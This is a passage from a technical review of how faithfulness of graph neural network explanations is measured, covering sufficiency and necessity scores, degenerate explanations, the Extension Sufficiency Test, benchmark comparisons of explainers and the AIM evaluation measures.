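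The choice of divergence matters less when both options compare all the class probabilities, because a perfect sufficiency score under one is then also perfect under the other. A score based only on the predicted label's probability can miss changes in the other classes. If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39, that score gives a perfect sufficiency of 1, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0.25.

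To see whether this matters in practice, Azzolin and colleagues compared three networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, each of which selects a subgraph and then predicts from it. They used Motif2, a set of artificial graphs in which a house, a five-node ring or a crane-shaped motif determines the label. The motifs hang on ladders, trees and wheels in the training data and on other kinds of base in a separate test set. One version of the sufficiency test swaps the complement for that of another graph and also deletes random edges. The other only deletes random edges from the complement. The table gives sufficiency multiplied by 100, with the spread over five random seeds and each network's rank:

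| Network | Familiar bases, swap and delete | Familiar bases, delete only | New bases, swap and delete | New bases, delete only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 ± 3 (1st) | 82 ± 3 (2nd) | 83 ± 6 (2nd) | 88 ± 6 (1st) |
| GSAT | 78 ± 1 (2nd) | 84 ± 2 (1st) | 76 ± 2 (3rd) | 79 ± 3 (3rd) |
| CIGA | 65 ± 7 (3rd) | 73 ± 6 (3rd) | 85 ± 9 (1st) | 86 ± 3 (2nd) |

When the test stops swapping complements, LECI and GSAT switch ranks on familiar bases, and LECI and CIGA switch ranks on new bases. Chance could explain these reversals, because the two networks' ranges overlap in each case. There is better evidence that the scores themselves change. GSAT rises from 78 to 84 on familiar bases, which is more than the spread. CIGA goes from last place with 65 on familiar bases to first place with 85 on new bases, but that comparison changes the graphs being explained as well as the test.

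Azzolin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other datasets, one with motifs on increasingly large bases and one with coloured handwritten digits. On both datasets, the ranking was the same under the two kinds of change. In total, the ranking reversed in two of six comparisons, so it may well stay the same when the test changes, but researchers can't assume it will.

Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing the permitted changes to suit the application. An explanation that is perfectly sufficient under a wide set of changes is also perfectly sufficient under any narrower set, so they favour wide sets for high-stakes decisions and narrow ones where nobody is likely to tamper with the input. They also argue that a bank that certifies its explanations as faithful should have to disclose which changes it tested, because otherwise it could pick the test that gives its explanations the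 best score. Their advice is sensible, but a wider set also contains more graphs unlike the training data, and the network's output on those graphs may be arbitrary. If the set allows additions, a change could insert another class's motif next to the explanation, and then there may be no explanation that passes.

### Necessity scores that ignore irrelevant edges

Some of these tests also have a specific fault. A necessity score should fall when an explainer pads its explanation with edges that the network does not use. Fid+, robust Fid+ and the probability of necessity don't do this, and Azzolin and colleagues show why with a row of nodes:

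u1 ← u2 ← u3 ← … ← u10

Suppose a one-layer network labels node u1, so only the message from u2 can reach it. The perfect explanation is the single edge between u1 and u2. A bad explanation marks all nine edges. Fid+ deletes every marked edge, which cuts u1 off from u2 in both cases, so both explanations get the same score. Robust Fid+ deletes each marked edge with the same fixed probability. If that probability is 0.3, it removes the important edge in 30% of draws, however many useless edges are also marked.

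Their correction is to delete a fixed number of edges, b, chosen at random from the explanation. With b = 1, the test always removes the important edge from the one-edge explanation but removes it from the nine-edge explanation only one time in nine. In general, for an explanation with n edges of which r matter:

Chance of deleting at least one edge that matters = 1 − C(n − r, b) / C(n, b)

Here C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b edges out of n. The chance falls as useless edges increase n.

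If b is a fixed share of the explanation, it grows with the padding and the fault returns. If b is a share of each input graph, the score depends on the part of the graph outside the explanation. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of which matters, and b is 10% of the graph. In a graph with 10 edges, the test deletes one of the explanation's edges, which is the important one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so it always removes the important one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

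The row of nodes is an extreme case, because eight of its nine edges cannot affect the prediction at all. An explainer that stays within the target node's computation graph would never mark them. When a network labels whole graphs, every edge can have some effect, so the size of the fault has to come from experiments. Azzolin and colleagues tested GSAT on Motif2 with explanations that covered the top 30% and the top 90% of edges:

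| Necessity score (higher is better) | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Fid+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Corrected score | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Robust Fid+ rises by only three points, while the corrected score falls by 20. Robust Fid+ deleted 30% of the marked edges, which is about 9% of the graph for the small explanation and 27% for the large one. Since deleting three times as many edges barely raised the score, the extra edges in the large explanation were probably mostly irrelevant to GSAT.

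The size of the fall depends partly on the settings. Here b was 30% of the average graph, so in a graph of average size the corrected test deleted all of the small explanation but only a third of the large one. For the large explanation, at 90%, both tests deleted about a third of it yet gave scores of 34 and 21, so the scores also differ for some reason unrelated to padding. The case against robust Fid+ is stronger than this single comparison suggests, because Azzolin and colleagues found the same general pattern with much smaller values of b (3%, 5% and 10%), with LECI as well as GSAT, and on a set of real molecules.

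### When only the whole graph is perfectly faithful

Even with better permitted changes, a perfect score may not mean that an explanation is useful. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if every permitted change to it alters the network's output and no permitted change to its complement does. They prove that, for one important kind of network, such an explanation contains no information about what the network learned.

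The result concerns injective GNNs, in which different inputs always produce different outputs. The averaging network in the P–Q–R–S example is not injective. P's final number gives equal weight to the features of P and Q, so raising P's feature by 1 and lowering Q's by 1 leaves that number unchanged. Some GNNs, such as the graph isomorphism network, are designed to be injective because this lets them tell more graphs apart.

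In an injective network, altering any edge or feature that can reach the prediction changes the output, even if only slightly. A strictly faithful explanation must therefore include all of these edges and features. For node classification with L layers, this means everything within L steps of the target node, and for graph classification it means the entire graph.

An injective network's strictly faithful explanations don't depend on its learned weights, so a researcher could write them down without looking at the network. If two injective networks had the same number of layers, and one was trained to detect toxic molecules and the other on random labels, they would have identical strictly faithful explanations for every molecule.

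The proof assumes that the test only removes or alters parts of the graph and counts any change in the predicted probabilities, so it does not apply to scores that only check whether the predicted label changes. Azzolin and colleagues also cite doubts about whether real networks can learn to be injective, so trained networks may only come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

Azzolin and colleagues propose settling for explanations that are faithful enough and much smaller than the whole graph. Suppose a network gives a house graph with 26 edges a probability of 0.95, and altering the 20 edges outside the house never changes this by more than 0.01. The only strictly faithful explanation is all 26 edges, but with a tolerance of 0.02, the six edges of the house are sufficient. Those six edges would fail the same test for a network that relied on the average number of links per node, because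 changing the other 20 edges would affect its output. The near-faithful explanation therefore depends on what the network learned. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, but the explanation may change with the tolerance someone chooses.

The theorem also leaves out networks like GSAT that predict from a subgraph they select. Such a network could have a small and strictly faithful explanation if its selection never changed when the complement did and if its second module received nothing from outside the selection. Popular designs do not meet these conditions, and Azzolin and colleagues tried to bring them closer. One change was to give unselected edges a weight of exactly zero. For a network called RAGE, this raised faithfulness from 33 to 46 on an artificial dataset without hurting accuracy. For GSAT on Motif2, it lowered faithfulness from 61 to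 24 and accuracy from 92% to 53%, apparently because exact zeros interfere with training. (These faithfulness scores are the best of three explanation sizes, so they are somewhat generous.)

On two real datasets, one of molecules and one of sentences, LECI and GSAT gave nearly the same importance to every edge and were about as accurate as an ordinary GNN. Azzolin and colleagues suspect that these tasks depend on information from throughout the graph. If so, low scores for small subgraphs would be correct.

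### Minimal explanations with a score of zero

An explanation can also be too small to score well. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph. Many self-explainable GNNs are designed to find such subgraphs. If such a network is always right and either keeps or drops each edge completely, several common training objectives reach their minimum only when it outputs trivial explanations.

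They prove that these explanations can have zero faithfulness. Their example is a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph contains at least one edge. For a triangle, any single edge is a trivial explanation, since one edge is enough for a "yes". Removing that edge leaves two others, so the output is still "yes" and necessity is zero. Faithfulness is a harmonic mean that includes necessity, so it is zero too.

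Only an explanation with all three edges scores above zero, and its score depends on which changes the test permits. If the test always deletes the whole explanation, the full triangle scores 0.77, the highest value the formula allows for a test based on labels. If the test deletes a random selection of the marked edges, the answer changes only when all three are deleted, and the score drops to 0.23.

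The single edge scores zero because the triangle contains redundant evidence, like the molecule with two toxic groups, so the score doesn't mean the edge is a mistake. An explanation has non-zero necessity only if it overlaps every minimal piece of evidence that is enough to produce the label. In a graph with five houses where any one house is enough, the explanation has to include part of each house. A chemist who wants one reason why a molecule counts as toxic may prefer the trivial explanation, but a chemist who wants to make the molecule safe needs to know about every toxic group.

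Trivial explanations have a different weakness, which sufficiency scores do not detect. Suppose a second classifier outputs "yes" only if no node is isolated. On any graph where the two classifiers agree, they have the same trivial explanations. For the triangle, one edge with its two end nodes is enough for either classifier, so a reader can't tell from the explanation which rule produced the answer. The reader also learns little from the explanation of a "no". If a graph has two linked nodes and one isolated node, the second classifier outputs "no" because of the isolated node, but any of the three nodes on its own is a valid trivial explanation.

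A stricter definition, the prime implicant explanation, gives different explanations for the two rules. It is a minimal subgraph that keeps the same label no matter which parts of the original graph are added back. On the triangle, the first classifier's explanation is still one edge. The second classifier's is two edges that cover all three nodes, because with only one edge, the third node could be added back without a link, which would change the label. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues note that prime implicants are very hard to compute and can be extremely large.

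The two definitions coincide when the label depends on whether a motif is present and the graph contains that motif, because the smallest subgraph that keeps the label is then also provably sufficient. Many tasks in this field have labels of this kind, but the result doesn't apply to graphs that lack the motif, and it doesn't guarantee that the subgraph is necessary when the motif occurs twice.

### Rankings of explainers in two benchmarks

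These theorems describe what can happen to an explanation's score, but practitioners usually want to know which explainer to use. Longa and colleagues complain that results are hard to compare because each new study tends to use its own benchmarks or metrics. Two large comparisons that do not need reference explanations show how much the rankings agree.

*GraphFramEx* compared explainers on node classification. On ten public datasets, Saliency (plain gradients) had the highest characterization score, averaged over four versions of the test. In the version that explains the predicted label and gives all kept edges equal weight, Occlusion came first, although it was about 10,000 times slower. Occlusion deletes each edge in turn and records the effect, so it resembles the score used to evaluate it.

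Most methods found sufficient explanations, but only Saliency, Occlusion and Distance reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any version. Distance ranks edges by how close they are to the target node, without using the neural network. It can still get a high Fid+ because deleting the nearest edges cuts the node off from the rest of the graph.

The ranking of the methods changed with the data. On the early artificial datasets, personalised PageRank did best and Saliency was among the least accurate methods. On a graph of eBay transactions, where the task was to explain correctly detected frauds, GNNExplainer was by far the best.

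In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran eight explainers on five datasets, with tasks that involve labels or numerical values for nodes and edges. They generated about two million explanations and scored feature and edge importance separately. They used three measures besides running time.

Stability is the similarity between two explanations that the same explainer gives for the same prediction. It equals 1 minus half the distance between their vectors of importance scores, with each vector scaled to length 1.

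Effective compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction when changes are made in the explainer's order of importance. Lower is better, and counting stops at 100. A change to an edge deletes it, and a change to a feature replaces its value with one from a typical example that has a different prediction.

Pertinence compares the explainer's order of changes with many random orders of the same changes. The score is the average share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output strictly more than a random order has. Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random explanation.

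The results for node classification include these:

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Feature compactness | Edge compactness | Feature stability | Edge stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
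| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, does well throughout and takes about a hundredth of a second. GNNExplainer appears excellent for features but close to random for edges, a difference that a single combined score would hide. The feature mask may also have contributed much of GNNExplainer's success in the eBay result, since *GraphFramEx* applied its edge and feature masks together.

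### How to read stability and pertinence

Every deterministic explainer has a stability of 1.00, because it repeats the same calculation. An explainer that always returned the same arbitrary ranking would also score 1.00. Stability only identifies methods with a random element, here GNNExplainer and GraphMask, which is how Nerini and colleagues use it.

Explanations can have a stability just below 1 and still produce very different rankings. Nerini and colleagues describe 0 as the score of completely random explanations, but two long, independent lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a stability of about 0.65. If the numbers all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the stability is about 0.92, even though the rankings are unrelated. GNNExplainer's top-ranked edges could therefore change considerably despite its stability of 0.96 for edges.

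Pertinence has the opposite problem, because ties count as failures. Suppose a prediction depends on one edge out of ten. An explainer that ranks this edge first gets 0.90, since one random order in ten also puts it first and ties. An explainer that ranks it second gets only 0.40, the average of 0% wins at the first step and 80% at the second. That score is below 0.5 but more than twice the 0.19 that a random ranking would average.

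Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties push scores below 0.5, especially when there are few features or many relevant ones. Their guidelines still recommend rejecting explanations that score below 0.5, although they add that some tasks legitimately produce low values. Without knowing the share of ties, we cannot tell whether the 0.54 for GNNExplainer's edges means its ranking is almost random, or whether the 0.43 for GraphMask means its ranking is worse than random. Scoring a random explainer the same way would have given the right baseline for each task.

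### What agreement between the benchmarks can validate

Nerini and colleagues say their results cross-validate earlier benchmarks, including *GraphFramEx*, because gradient methods again do well. This is true of gradient methods as a family, but Saliency, the overall winner on real data in *GraphFramEx*, falls well behind Input×Gradient and integrated gradients in the newer study. In node classification, GNNExplainer also beats it on features. Saliency usually drops the sign of the gradient, so it can't distinguish edges that support a prediction from edges that count against it. This may explain some of its poor performance in the newer study, but not its earlier success. The two studies also used different datasets and explanation sizes, and treated features differently.

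Nerini and colleagues compared only explainers that handle every task, score both features and edges, and have an open-source licence. This excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer, so the finding that simple gradient methods match or beat more complex ones does not cover two of the best-known complex methods. Nerini and colleagues' own software is proprietary, which makes the results harder for others to check.

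In the study, explainers with high pertinence also tend to have good effective compactness. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both measures come from the same sequence of changes. An order of changes that alters the prediction after a few steps will usually have outperformed random orders over those steps.

Agreement between pertinence and fidelity is a form of convergent validity. If two teams with different code, data and formulas both find that gradient methods do well, the result is less likely to come from a programming error or one odd dataset. This agreement is weaker evidence that either score measures faithfulness, because both depend on how the network responds to altered graphs.

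Input×Gradient also has a built-in advantage on such tests because it estimates how much the output would fall if an input were set to zero. In the P–Q–R–S example, it gives R's feature an importance of 2, and setting that feature to zero lowers the output by exactly 2. An explainer that predicts the effect of a deletion should do well on a deletion test, even if the network can't handle the altered graph sensibly.

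## Can the metrics catch an explanation known to be false?

Deletion tests can agree with each other without measuring faithfulness. A more direct check is whether a metric gives a bad score to an explanation known to be false.

This check requires less knowledge than comparing an explanation with a reference explanation, which is valid only if the network used the reference. To show that an explanation is false, a researcher only has to show that the network needed something the explanation leaves out. Any metric that rates the explanation as faithful is then wrong, whatever the correct explanation is. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, point out that researchers had validated faithfulness metrics with reference explanations or progressively corrupted ones, but had rarely tested them on explanations known to be false.

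### An explanation that only signals the answer

Their example uses graphs of red and blue nodes with random links. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both without links. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the two modules of a self-explainable GNN follow these rules:

| Graph | Node the first module selects | Label the second module predicts |
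|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | Green | Negative |
| More blue nodes than red | Violet | Positive |

This network labels every graph correctly. For a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones, the first module compares the two colours and marks the green node. The second module then maps green to the label "negative". Someone who trusted the explanation would conclude that green nodes make a graph negative.

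The green node cannot be the basis for the prediction. Every graph contains one green and one violet node, so a network that used only those two would give every graph the same label. This network is always right, so it must have used the red and blue nodes, which the explanation omits. Azzolin and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation, one that signals the predicted label but is unrelated to how the network inferred it. Swapping green and violet in both rules produces an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

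### Why the usual scores miss it

Robust Fid− deletes random edges outside the explanation. This does not change the number of red or blue nodes, so the prediction stays the same and the green node appears perfectly sufficient. Robust Fid+ cannot be computed because the green node has no edges to delete.

Another sufficiency score, Suf, replaces the complement with the complement from another graph. In the implementation Azzolin and colleagues tested, the other graph has the same label, so the replacement for a negative graph also has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. The prediction again stays the same.

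Ordinary Fid− keeps only the explanation. A graph with only one green node has no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the network still predicts "negative" and the explanation passes. The violet node alone also produces a tie, which changes the prediction from positive to negative, so that explanation fails. Fid− can therefore catch the false explanations of positive graphs but not those of negative graphs.

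Combining Fid− with Fid+ does not help. Removing the green node leaves the second module without its signal and makes its output maximally uncertain. The green node therefore appears necessary as well as sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity scores are unsuitable for finding degenerate explanations. Because the second module depends on the signal, removing the signal changes the output even when the signal is unrelated to the task.

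### A test that varies everything outside the explanation

Each of these scores permits only one kind of change. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph:

EST = largest distance between the output on G and the output on G′, where explanation ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

A lower EST score is better. In the general template for sufficiency scores, EST allows any combination of node and edge deletions in the complement and takes the maximum instead of the average, so that many deletions with little effect can't mask one with a large effect.

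A graph of realistic size has too many possible G′ to try them all, since 30 nodes outside the explanation already allow more than a billion node selections, so the algorithm samples graphs at random. It always keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with probability 1/2, and then keeps each remaining edge outside the explanation with probability 1/2. It runs the whole network on each sampled graph and records the largest change in the output.

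In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, the surviving blue nodes outnumber the surviving red ones in about 14% of draws. In those draws, the first module stops selecting the green node. With 50 draws, EST is almost certain to find at least one such case and expose the explanation as false.

### How many false explanations each metric rejects

For their benchmark, Azzolin and colleagues used accurate self-explainable networks that deliberately mark uninformative nodes, such as background pixels or punctuation. They then calculated a rejection ratio for each metric:

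Rejection ratio = share of explanations for which at least one tested change alters the predicted label

The condition is reversed for necessity scores, which reject an explanation if at least one change to it leaves the label the same. The researchers allowed up to 50 changes per graph and also counted a nearly undecided output as a changed label. Since all the explanations are false, a higher ratio is better.

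The table gives the range in percent over three networks, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. The digits are images converted to graphs of small patches, and the sentences are labeled by sentiment as positive or negative. Counterfactual fidelity (CF) tests whether the output changes when the importance scores are randomly altered, as it should if the explanation is faithful.

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Suf | CF | Robust Fid− | EST |
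|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–3 | 5–50 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 91–95 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 99 | 55–69 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Sentences | 8–51 | 9–44 | 7–14 | 23–42 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

Suf accepts nearly all the false explanations in the colour data, and Fid+ accepts about 95% of those in MUTAG. EST is the only metric that always rejects at least 48% of them, but it doesn't always reject the most. Suf rejects slightly more on MUTAG, and both Suf and robust Fid− come within a percentage point of EST on digits. For GSAT on the colour data, CF rejects 50% and EST 49%. For DIR on the sentences, Fid− rejects 50% and EST 49%.

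A metric could get a perfect rejection ratio by rejecting everything, so Azzolin and colleagues also tested explanations that contain all the relevant information. In the colour data, these mark every red node in a negative graph and every blue node in a positive one. If a graph has three red and two blue nodes and the explanation marks the three red ones, deleting anything else cannot make blue the majority. EST rejected 1% of these explanations on the colour data and 1% to 7% on the digits. Fid− and robust Fid− also rejected few, except on one network each. Suf rejected 76% to 93% on the colour data and 35% to 86% on the digits, so its high ratios in the benchmark may have little to do with recognising false explanations.

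This check somewhat favours EST, because it defines sufficiency by the kind of change EST makes. Suf might combine the three red nodes with 40 blue ones from a graph that had 50 red nodes, which would rightly change the label. Even so, a score that rates the green node as sufficient and the complete set of red nodes as insufficient cannot identify degenerate explanations in this data.

### What EST cannot establish

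EST rejects only about half of the false explanations in the colour data, probably largely because it searches at random. In a graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes, blue would outnumber red in roughly one draw in 700,000, so 50 draws would almost never find a change of label. With more draws, EST's rejection ratio for GSAT on this data rises to about 65%, while the other metrics either don't improve or level off at around 17%. EST results should therefore be reported with the number of draws, and a pass means only that the search found no counterexample.

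The larger problem is that thinned graphs can be out-of-distribution. EST takes the worst result, so one arbitrary prediction is enough to reject a faithful explanation. If each draw had an independent 5% chance of changing the label because the graph looked strange, 50 draws would reject a perfect explanation 92% of the time. Using more draws to catch more false explanations would also increase these false alarms.

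Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider approving a deceptive explanation worse than rejecting an honest one. That suits an auditor, but it makes rejections on real molecules hard to interpret. They could run their check with sufficient explanations only on the colours and digits, where they knew how to solve the task. Nobody knows this for MUTAG, so it is unclear how many of the rejections there were due to missing information and how many to unnatural molecules.

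Like Fid−, EST also ignores padding. The whole graph always passes, and so does any sufficient explanation with irrelevant nodes added to it.

### False explanations from ordinary training

A GNN can produce degenerate explanations even when no one intends it to mislead. Many self-explainable GNNs are trained to predict correctly while keeping their explanations small, and a single green node is as small as a non-empty explanation can be. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN, can reach the lowest possible expected loss with such explanations. The proof assumes that each node is either fully relevant or fully irrelevant. It shows that the training objective permits these solutions, but not that training will find them.

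To see how often this happens, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same kinds of network without specifying which nodes to mark. The descriptions in the table come from individual training runs, and the percentages are averages over several runs.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | What the explanations mark | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GSAT | 100.0 | One red or one blue node | 59.3 | 12.0 |
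| Colours | DIR | 98.0 | The violet node or one blue node | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| Colours | SMGNN | 98.9 | Green and violet nodes in negative graphs | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | The digit and some background | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | Background | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | The whole sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5 | Punctuation and common function words | 49.5 | 37.8 |
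| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | Emotional words | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Ordinary training does not always produce false explanations. GSAT found the digits, and SMGNN marked words that plausibly determine a sentence's sentiment. But both designs failed on other data. In the run where SMGNN marked green and violet nodes, EST rejected 99% of the explanations for negative graphs and Fid− rejected none.

GSAT's explanations of the colour data fail less badly. The one red node they show has some connection with the label, but it doesn't show that the network has to compare all the red and blue nodes. These explanations resemble the trivial ones discussed earlier, which contain just enough of the graph to preserve the label.

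The researchers adjusted the settings to encourage small explanations, so "ordinary" needs some qualification. On the colour data, DIR could keep only 1% of the nodes instead of its earlier 50%. On the digits, some SMGNN networks gave almost every node a very low score, so the researchers rescaled the scores before applying a cut-off, which may partly explain the background pixels in those explanations. On MUTAG, EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations and 75.2% of SMGNN's, but the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to judge by eye whether these explanations are faithful.

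### Plausible explanations can hide a shortcut

A careful reader would probably be suspicious of an explanation that marks a green node or a comma. A false explanation that matches the reader's expectations is more dangerous. Azzolin and colleagues tested this case by colouring two corner patches of each digit image according to its label, so that a network could use either the digit or the colours. They obtained networks whose explanations marked the digit and its immediate surroundings with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly marked nodes) of about 99%.

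When the researchers swapped the corner colours for those of other digits, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Random guessing would have achieved about 10%, so the swapped colours were leading the networks to wrong predictions. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to 9.6% and 8.7% respectively. The networks therefore used both the colours and the digit, but the explanations showed only the digit.

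These explanations would have scored nearly full marks against a reference explanation. The colour swap is also better evidence than most deletion tests, because every colour had appeared during training. Among the faithfulness metrics, robust Fid− rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 15.7% of GSAT's, while EST rejected 50.7% and 54.0%. Fid− matched EST for SMGNN, at 50.7%, but rejected somewhat fewer of GSAT's explanations, at 45.3%.

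### Comparing an explanation with a random one

A simpler check is whether an explanation scores better than a random subgraph. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested this for four self-explainable networks on four datasets. For each explanation, they drew a random subgraph of the same size and scored both the same way. One dataset, BaMS, consists of artificial graphs whose label depends on whether exactly two of three motifs are present.

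| Network and dataset | Score | Explanation | Random subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN on MUTAG | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ProtGNN on MUTAG | Fid− (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs | Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+P on BaMS | Fid− (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| PIGNN+P on BaMS | Fid+ (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| GISST on BaMS | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.13 |

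On MUTAG, ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both get a perfect unfaithfulness score of zero, evidently because the network's probabilities hardly change whatever part of the molecule it receives. The four identical values for PIGNN+P on BaMS suggest that this network may assign the same label to any incomplete graph, in which case neither fidelity score measures anything about the explanation. On BA-2Motifs, PIGNN+P labels every graph correctly, but removing its explanations almost never changes the label, while removing a random subgraph changes it half the time.

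Christiansen and colleagues also write that GISST's unfaithfulness on BaMS is 45% worse than random, but their table shows it as slightly better. Many differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the study is better evidence for using a baseline than for any ranking of the networks. Azzolin and colleagues later turned the comparison into a ratio in an appendix to their work on trivial explanations. They divided the faithfulness of shuffled explanations by that of the originals, so a value of 1 means that an explanation is no more faithful than a shuffled one.

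A false explanation can still beat the baseline. In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, removing the green node disrupts the prediction, but removing any other single node leaves it unchanged. The false explanation would therefore score much better than a random node on Fid+.

### Giving a network its own explanation

Another check runs a self-explainable GNN on the subgraph it has just selected. If the subgraph contains all the evidence for the prediction, the network should select the same subgraph again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between the edge scores from the two passes, for example as a mean absolute difference. If four edges score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in the first pass and 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, the mean absolute difference is 0.1, all from the third edge.

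The scores can change because the network calculates them from node representations built by message passing. Weakening the unselected edges changes the messages that reach each node, which can change the scores of the selected edges. In tests on BA-2Motifs, the changes occurred mainly on edges outside the planted motif. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network gives some edges a stable signal of their own, while the scores of others depend on their surroundings. They present this as a hypothesis because they infer the types of edge from how the scores behave.

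Self-consistency would not catch the false explanation in the colour example. Given only the green node, the network finds a tie and selects green again, so the explanation is perfectly consistent. A network can also become consistent by selecting everything. When Tai and colleagues trained a graph attention network for self-consistency on a version of MUTAG, the average edge score rose to 99.99% of the maximum, while AUC against the reference explanations fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. Adding a penalty on explanation size raised AUC to 98.3%.

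Tai and colleagues mainly use inconsistency to clean up explanations. They reduce each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed:

new score = old score × (1 − η × change), with a minimum of 0

The setting η controls the strength of the correction. If η is 1, an edge that falls from 0.7 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.42. In the main experiments, the correction raised AUC against the reference explanations in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points. Results were mixed for Fid−, the share of predictions that change when the network receives only the explanation. For the graph attention network on the molecules, AUC rose from 91.7% to 93.1%, but Fid− also rose, from 0.37% to 1.22%.

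Given this conflict, Tai and colleagues distrust fidelity and rely mainly on the annotated references. They consider the out-of-distribution problem especially serious for Fid+, because the network was never trained on the complements of explanations. They also object that redundant explanations score well on Fid−. The graph attention network achieved its excellent Fid− of 0.37% with explanations whose average edge score was 89% of the maximum, so they left out very little of the molecule.

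Both objections are sound, but relying on annotated references requires evidence that the networks used what the annotators marked. Tai and colleagues state that earlier work independently verified this for all four datasets. Three of the new paper's four authors were on the team that did that earlier work, so the verification is less independent than it sounds.

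## Can a whole network be given an interpretability score?

A bank choosing between two equally accurate GNNs may want to know which one is easier to explain. It could explain many predictions of each network, score the explanations and compare the averages, but each average depends on the explainer and the dataset as well as the network.

In this invented example, two explainers work on the same graphs, and higher scores are better:

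| | Explainer X | Explainer Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Network 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Network 1 looks easier to explain with X, and network 2 with Y. Network 2 has the higher average, but adding a third explainer that behaves just like X would change the averages to 0.67 and 0.63, putting network 1 ahead. The choice of graphs can also change the ranking. If a network relies on a compact motif for one class and on scattered evidence for the other, its average will rise with the share of graphs from the first class.

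### The ten measures of AIM

Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, propose ten measures for comparing networks, called AIM for accuracy, instance-level explanations and model-level explanations. An instance-level explanation is the explanation subgraph for one prediction. A model-level explanation is a graph that shows the patterns the network detects across a whole dataset.

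Proszewska and Siddharth apply AIM mainly to two designs with built-in model-level explanations. A graph kernel network learns a set of small graphs, called filters. It compares every node's neighbourhood with each filter using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two graphs (for example, by counting the walks they have in common). It then combines the scores for each filter and uses the results to predict the label. A prototype network such as ProtGNN works in much the same way, but its prototypes are vectors instead of graphs, so a researcher has to match each one to a real graph to visualise it. They call both filters and prototypes concepts.

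| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| A1, instance-level accuracy | Jaccard overlap between the nodes in the explanation and in the reference |
| A2, model-level accuracy | Similarity between each reference motif and the closest concept |
| I1, sufficiency | How often the label survives random deletion of about half the nodes outside the explanation |
| I2, necessity | How often the label changes after deletion of the explanation and about half the other nodes |
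| I3 and I4, robustness | Overlap between explanations before and after small changes to node features (I3) or edges (I4) that leave the label the same |
| I5, consistency | Overlap between two explanations of the same graph |
| M1 and M2, correctness | How much instance-level explanations change after random changes to the concepts' node features (M1) or edges (M2) |
| M3, redundancy | How weakly the concepts' similarity scores correlate across the dataset |

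All ten are supposed to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better. The printed formula for M3 doesn't, because it adds up the correlations for m(m − 1)/2 pairs of concepts but divides by m(m − 1). A network whose concepts were all identical would therefore score 0.5 instead of 0.

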